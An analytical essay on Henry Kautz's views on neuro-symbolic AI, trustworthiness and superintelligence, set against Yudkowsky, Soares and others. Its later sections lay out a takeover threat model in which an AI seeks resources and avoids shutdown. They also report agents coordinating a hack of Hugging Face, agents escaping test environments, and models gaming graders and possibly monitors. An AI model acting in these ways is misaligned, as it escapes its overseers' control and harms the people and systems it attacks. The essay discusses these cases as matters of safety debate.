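Newer models need a solver's help less. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared models that reason step by step in words with models that translate the problem for a solver. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the solver added less than 2% on three standard tests. It mattered more on artificial problems that took 14 to 17 steps, where the solver-aided systems kept 76.7% of their accuracy and the models reasoning in words kept 62.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are now well behind the best models.

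Kautz originally expected networks to do the fast thinking and leave the slow thinking to other programs. His argument is weaker now that networks have learned to do much of the slow thinking too. A solver still provides a guarantee about each step, so the case for including one depends more on trust than it did in 2022.

### His chapter for AAAI

Kautz discusses trust most fully in the research report from AAAI (2025). He is the only chair of its chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, though the other panel members could comment on it. He defines a factual system as one that does not output false statements. Trustworthiness also includes being understandable to people, being robust and respecting human values, but he leaves human values to other chapters.

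Kautz describes many methods besides reasoning tools. The main one is fine-tuning, which means further training on specialist documents or on people's ratings of answers. Another is retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and has the model answer from them. Kautz warns that a system searching the whole web may pick up errors and even satire. Another method breaks a question into smaller steps and has the model check its tentative conclusions. Engineers can also write rules that every answer must obey and discard the answers that break them, a service Amazon already sells.

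To make systems easier to understand, Kautz suggests replacing a neural network with a simpler model where possible, or having a language model reduce complex information to a decision tree, a chart of simple questions that a person can follow. Researchers can also look inside a network for the concepts it has learned.

Kautz concludes that factuality is "far from solved". He cites SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions made by OpenAI (he credits it to Google). In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Those models are now two years old, so their performance is weak evidence about current ones.

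Logic solvers do not address this kind of error. If a model supplies a false fact, the solver will reason correctly from it to a false conclusion. Kautz's 2024 paper relies on the language model to find background knowledge, and he suspects that models will be good at this. His warning about satire a few months later is a reason to be less confident that they will.

The chapter also reports a survey of AI researchers, whose opinions are separate from Kautz's. Asked what would make AI more trustworthy, 77% rated new neural network designs as important or very important, 70% gave that rating to enabling models to describe their reasoning, and 61% gave it to using understandable models instead of neural networks. About 60% did not expect a solution to factuality or trustworthiness soon, and 59% thought that trustworthiness is poorly defined.

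The report's stronger case for logic is in a separate chapter on reasoning, which Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati chaired. They contrast formal reasoning, which guarantees that conclusions follow from the premises, with the merely plausible reasoning of language models. In that chapter's survey, 61.8% of respondents estimated that symbolic methods must make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person.

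The July 2026 video panel covered many of the same topics as Kautz's chapter, including fine-tuning, retrieval, checking outputs and simpler models. The conversation may have taken place earlier, because Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025) lists a webinar on the subject under 17 November 2025. Smith does not attribute any view to a particular speaker, so the panel adds nothing certain to what Kautz wrote in the chapter.

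### Are neuro-symbolic systems easier to explain?

The puzzle shows why people expect neuro-symbolic systems to be easier to understand. Anyone who learns the notation can read GPT-4's 33 conditions and check that the answer satisfies each one, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside GPT-4. But the conditions don't explain why GPT-4 took "to the right" to mean anywhere to the right. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) says more generally that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic steps but do not show how the network arrived at its symbols.

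A neuro-symbolic system can give right answers even when its neural network misreads the input. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a symbolic program adds them, and the network learns only from whether the total is correct. If the examples always pair a 3 with a 4, the network could mistake each digit for the other and still get 7 every time. The explanation would look sensible but be false. According to *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), earlier work found that neuro-symbolic systems routinely take reasoning shortcuts. Many researchers had claimed that these systems are trustworthy, but nobody had yet fully tested that claim across the different requirements of trustworthiness.

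The literature on explainability has a similar gap. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic work on privacy, fairness, safety or interpretability. All but two of the papers they selected were about interpretability, and they note that researchers in that field generally judge the interpretability of their own systems. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, also advises caution about explainability, even though the logic in neuro-symbolic systems is often readable.

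Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, start from the view that the interaction between the neural and symbolic parts obscures what a system does. Their method first explains the symbolic part to identify which of the network's outputs mattered to the decision, then explains only those outputs. In the digit example, it would direct attention to how the network read each digit, which is where the error was. This leaves less of the network's behavior to explain, but explaining it is still the hard part of the problem.

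Even a correct explanation may not lead people to trust a system the right amount. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite studies in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts, and others in which useless explanations made people rely on AI too much. By contrast, doctors did not trust the expert system MYCIN, even though its rules were readable.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

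Mathematics provides the best evidence that a symbolic program can make a neural network's work trustworthy. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, certified it. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the model or understand how it found the proof.

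This supports Kautz's idea of joining a neural network to an exact reasoner, but divides the work differently. In his puzzle the network translated and the solver found the answer, whereas here the network found the answer and the symbolic program checked it. Checking an argument is much easier than finding one, so this arrangement can handle problems far too hard for a solver to search.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean's language, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. That is manageable in mathematics, where experts can agree on precise definitions. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. Confirming that a formal statement captures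 the intended meaning is much harder in medicine or law. A hospital that wanted the same guarantee for a diagnosis would first have to define in symbols everything that makes a diagnosis correct.

A correct proof can still fall short of other research standards, such as properly crediting earlier work, which a proof checker cannot test. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

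## Superintelligence: his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and where he stands among others

The systems that found these proofs are far stronger than any that existed when Kautz first wrote about superintelligence. In his 2022 article he wrote that "we are nowhere near" it. By 2025 he thought it "may well be coming and might be dangerous", though he still opposed a ban.

### How his view changed

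Kautz changed his mind about existing systems first. In his 2024 paper for Nerode and Liu's workshop, he wrote that GPT-4 "woke up" and teased his colleagues for saying for 50 years that AI was 50 years away. He added that nearly all of them still thought true AI was at least a decade away. He came close to the idea of superintelligence, without naming it, when he described what reasoning tools would add. He wrote that a language model alone is better than people at some things and worse at others, but that if it also reasoned correctly, it could do everything people can and more. He called such an intelligence "super-human-like".

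Someone who believed that in 2024 had little reason to think superintelligence was far off, so his 2025 view is less of a jump than it looks. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly, which favours his later view over the earlier one.

Kautz's 2025 view comes from a slide deck titled "Categorial Imperatives for AI". The University of Virginia's *Talks* page does not list it, and there is no record of the spoken argument. Slides preserve conclusions better than reasons, so the objections below are his, but most of the reasoning used to test them is not.

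### The argument for a ban

In the slides, Kautz replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, claim that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with what the AI companies want. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to make machines that exceed every human at all mental tasks, not chatbots.

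The next step concerns alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argues that AI systems are "grown not crafted". Engineers run a training procedure that rewards good behaviour, but they do not write the resulting goals and cannot read them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy because they ended up wanting the taste. A machine trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that merely went along with helpfulness during training.

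An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. So a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have reason to take control from people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would succeed, and that nobody would be left to learn from the failure, as engineers normally do. They conclude that governments should agree to stop the research everywhere, and in the book they suggest that inspectors monitor anyone who owns more than eight of 2024's best AI chips.

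### Kautz's objections

Kautz objects that all this extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the argument has several steps, each of which could fail. If there were four steps and each had an 80% chance of being right, the conclusion would have only a 41% chance. Soares answered this kind of reasoning in 2022, arguing that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, because people would have to solve alignment, solve it in time, and get every leading developer to use the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

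It is hard to see how Yudkowsky and Soares could know that AI is like the ice cube. Kautz is right that the evidence doesn't support near-certainty, but it doesn't support reassurance either. His own claim of "nowhere near" was also an extrapolation, and he gave it up within about three years.

He also accuses them of anthropomorphism for assuming that a machine would have human drives, such as a wish to dominate. They would probably reply that they don't assume this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI could use your atoms for something else without hating or loving you. In their view, the drive for control comes from having any goals at all, and it is anthropomorphic to expect a clever machine to be kind.

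Kautz could draw a better version of this objection from his 2024 paper. His definition of intelligence there doesn't include wanting things, so a system could meet it and only answer questions. But companies now sell agents, which pursue a task over many steps and work around obstacles, so the systems people build do have something like goals. In the same paper, he insisted that language models have a non-human kind of intelligence. That makes it harder for anyone, including him, to predict what they will do.

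Kautz's third objection is about engineering. He expects developers to surround a powerful system with layers of safeguards, so that if one fails, another catches the failure. If each of three safeguards stops 90% of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets through. Soares replies with an analogy to computer security, where defenders also use layers and attackers still get in. Attackers look for a route past every layer, so the failures are no longer independent.

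Recent evidence favours Soares on this point. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a days-long hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. Those agents were not superintelligent, yet whatever layers of safeguards surrounded them did not stop the hack. Kautz could fairly answer that people found out, investigated and can now improve the safeguards, which is how aviation became safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that this works for weak systems, but they disagree with him about whether a system will ever be so strong that people could not recover from its first serious failure.

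Kautz puts some of his hope in transparency research, which studies what happens inside a neural network. If researchers can see a dangerous goal forming, they can intervene early. In 2024 he said he expected such research to go quickly because anyone with access to a language model can remove or stimulate parts of it and watch the result, as often as they like. Experiments on living brains, by contrast, are slow and raise ethical problems.

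Although experiments on AI models are simple to run, researchers still cannot easily tell what a model's goals are. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such misbehaviour and how training had produced them. If researchers could already see a dangerous goal forming, they would not have to reconstruct it afterwards. Even then, a warning would help only if the company that received it were willing to stop.

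Finally, Kautz doubts that intelligence leads to dominance. The link is weak among people, and few countries are run by their most intelligent citizens. Power also depends on money, allies, weapons and physical access, and a machine doesn't get these by thinking harder. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this is the wrong comparison, because the difference between a professor and a president is tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no say in what happens to their forests. A superintelligence also wouldn't be one isolated genius. Soares told Carnegie that the companies talk about a country of geniuses in a data centre.

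Kautz's own writing also weakens his argument here. He fears permanent dictatorship because he thinks AI can replace the enormous staff a secret police force used to need. If so, machine intelligence does bring dominance to whoever controls the machines, and the remaining dispute is whether those people would stay in control.

### Kant and the invented numbers

The slides' title refers to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a duty that binds you regardless of what you want or the consequences. One version is that you should act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow. Another is that you must never treat people merely as a means to your own ends.

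The usual alternative is to weigh consequences, and Kautz writes this out as a formula for the expected utility of creating superintelligence. Let p be the probability that it turns out badly:

U(create) = p × U(bad) + (1 − p) × U(good)

Kautz complains that with invented numbers you can get any answer you like. For example, suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −10,000. If the chance of the bad one is 1%, the expected value of building superintelligence is −1, so you should not build it. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected value is 49.5, so you should. Nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk in a technology that doesn't exist yet.

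He is right about numbers in that range. With these values the answer changes at a p of just under 1%, so anyone whose estimate is near there can reverse the answer by changing the estimate slightly. But most estimates of the danger are much higher.

| Probability of a bad outcome | U(create) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.5 |
| 1% | −1 |
| 5% | −405 |
| 50% | −4,950 |
| 95% | −9,495 |

In a large survey of AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. At 5%, the gamble is worthwhile only if you raise the value of a good outcome from 100 to more than 526. At 95%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the value must exceed 190,000, or 19 times the size of the catastrophe. So you can't get any answer you like from the formula without defending some very odd inputs. It mostly shows that the two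 sides disagree about p.

Kautz's formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a delay cuts the good outcome from 100 to 90, because some people die of diseases that AI would have cured, but gives researchers time to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The total is then about 39.6, compared with −1 without the delay. Advocates of a ban that lasts until the research is safe are making this comparison.

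Kant does not obviously help Kautz either. A company that gambles with everyone's life, without asking them, to be first looks like a clear case of treating people merely as a means, so Yudkowsky and Soares could cite Kant too. Kantian duties fit Kautz's narrower proposals much better, such as his ban on AI companions for children. A firm that sells these companions profits from a lonely child's attachment, and we can see what is wrong with that without estimating probabilities.

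### Banning uses and paying for science

Kautz concludes that a ban on superintelligence is unlikely and that nobody could enforce it. He wants governments to ban specific harmful uses and fund good ones, above all AI for science.

He had taken a similar position two years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Kautz, responded with their own letter. They acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy, new tools for criminals and effects on jobs. They asked governments to "insightfully regulate applications" and to make sure scientists could afford to study large models, but did not ask for a pause. Bart Selman, Kautz's old collaborator, signed both letters.

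Kautz has supported a ban on a technology before. In 2015 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons*, which called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". That position is in tension with his later view that human approval of each attack is not what makes military AI ethical. The signatories warned that autonomous weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them. The most powerful AI models, by contrast, need huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, in data centres too big to hide. In that respect, a ban on building them would be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous weapons.

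Enforcement would get harder over time, because better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit as low as eight chips, which would bring inspectors into ordinary university laboratories. Kautz has good reason to call such a ban unlikely, since both of the leading AI powers are promoting AI. In 2025 the United States launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up research, and China put science first in its national plan for spreading AI through the economy.

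AI for science is also less of an alternative to superintelligence than it sounds. Some scientific AI is narrow, such as the programs the AAAI leaders cited, which had revealed the structure of hundreds of thousands of proteins but can't do much else. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he might exempt systems trained only on biology from a ban, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban. But a general AI scientist would have to plan, run experiments and write code, and it could also do AI research.

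A more serious problem with regulating uses is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the product. The Decoder reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, that Anthropic's agents had escaped from test environments, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents at the major companies. A law about what customers may do with AI would not have covered any of these incidents. Kautz could extend his proposal by treating a company's internal work as a use, with its own rules on testing and containment. But such rules would govern how companies develop AI, which would bring him much closer to the position of the people he is arguing with.

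### Those who warn of catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, both signed the 2023 pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 they backed a statement from the Future of Life Institute that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

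Kautz agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence may come and may be dangerous. He disagrees with them about the burden of proof. Russell said the 2025 statement was not really a ban, only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it could cause extinction. On that view, a company must show that its system is safe before building it. Kautz would let companies build their systems and rely on safeguards to catch what goes wrong.

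Kautz is closer to Bengio than this suggests, because both want AI for science. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. Bengio has also specified what kind of AI he wants, and he intends his design to remove what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, gives a reason to doubt that people would notice problems in advance. He warned in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) that training rewards what people can measure, so systems may learn to score well without helping anyone. This is harder for Kautz to dismiss as extrapolation, because researchers already see models do it. It also weakens the case for layered safeguards, since a model that has learned to satisfy a grader may learn to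 do the same with a monitor.

### Those who doubt it

AAAI surveyed AI researchers for the 2025 report to which Kautz contributed. Of the 475 who responded, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. About 70% opposed halting research on such AI until people could fully control it. Kautz's views are consistent with both majorities, since he thinks a language model needs reasoning tools as well as size, and he doesn't want a halt. The respondents answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the survey is better evidence of what the field expected than of what will happen.

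Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, shares Kautz's enthusiasm for neuro-symbolic AI but not his opinion of today's models. In the 2024 paper, Kautz quotes him as saying that even the most advanced systems "do not possess consciousness or genuine understanding". Kautz replies by citing the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that consciousness is the brain's model of its own attention, and suggests that an AI model that comments on its own reasoning may have something similar. He also asked GPT-4 whether it was conscious. It answered no, then answered yes when he asked whether it had been told to say so. These answers prove little, because language models tend to go along with leading questions and cannot reliably report how they were trained.

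In a New York Times essay in September 2025, Marcus called imminent superintelligence a "fever dream". But he had signed the 2023 pause letter and wants much stricter regulation of AI companies. He thinks unreliable systems are dangerous because people trust them with things they can't do. People's views on superintelligence therefore don't determine their views on regulation, and Kautz, who believes in superintelligence, does not support a ban.

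Kautz's policies are closest to those of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Like Kautz, they distinguish intelligence from power, and they expect organisations to adopt AI slowly because of safety rules, habit and the need to test it in real conditions. They would rather make society resilient to AI's harms than restrict who may build it, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. But they reach these policies by denying that superintelligence is a useful way to think about AI. Kautz grants that superintelligence may be coming, so he has to rely much more on the safeguards.
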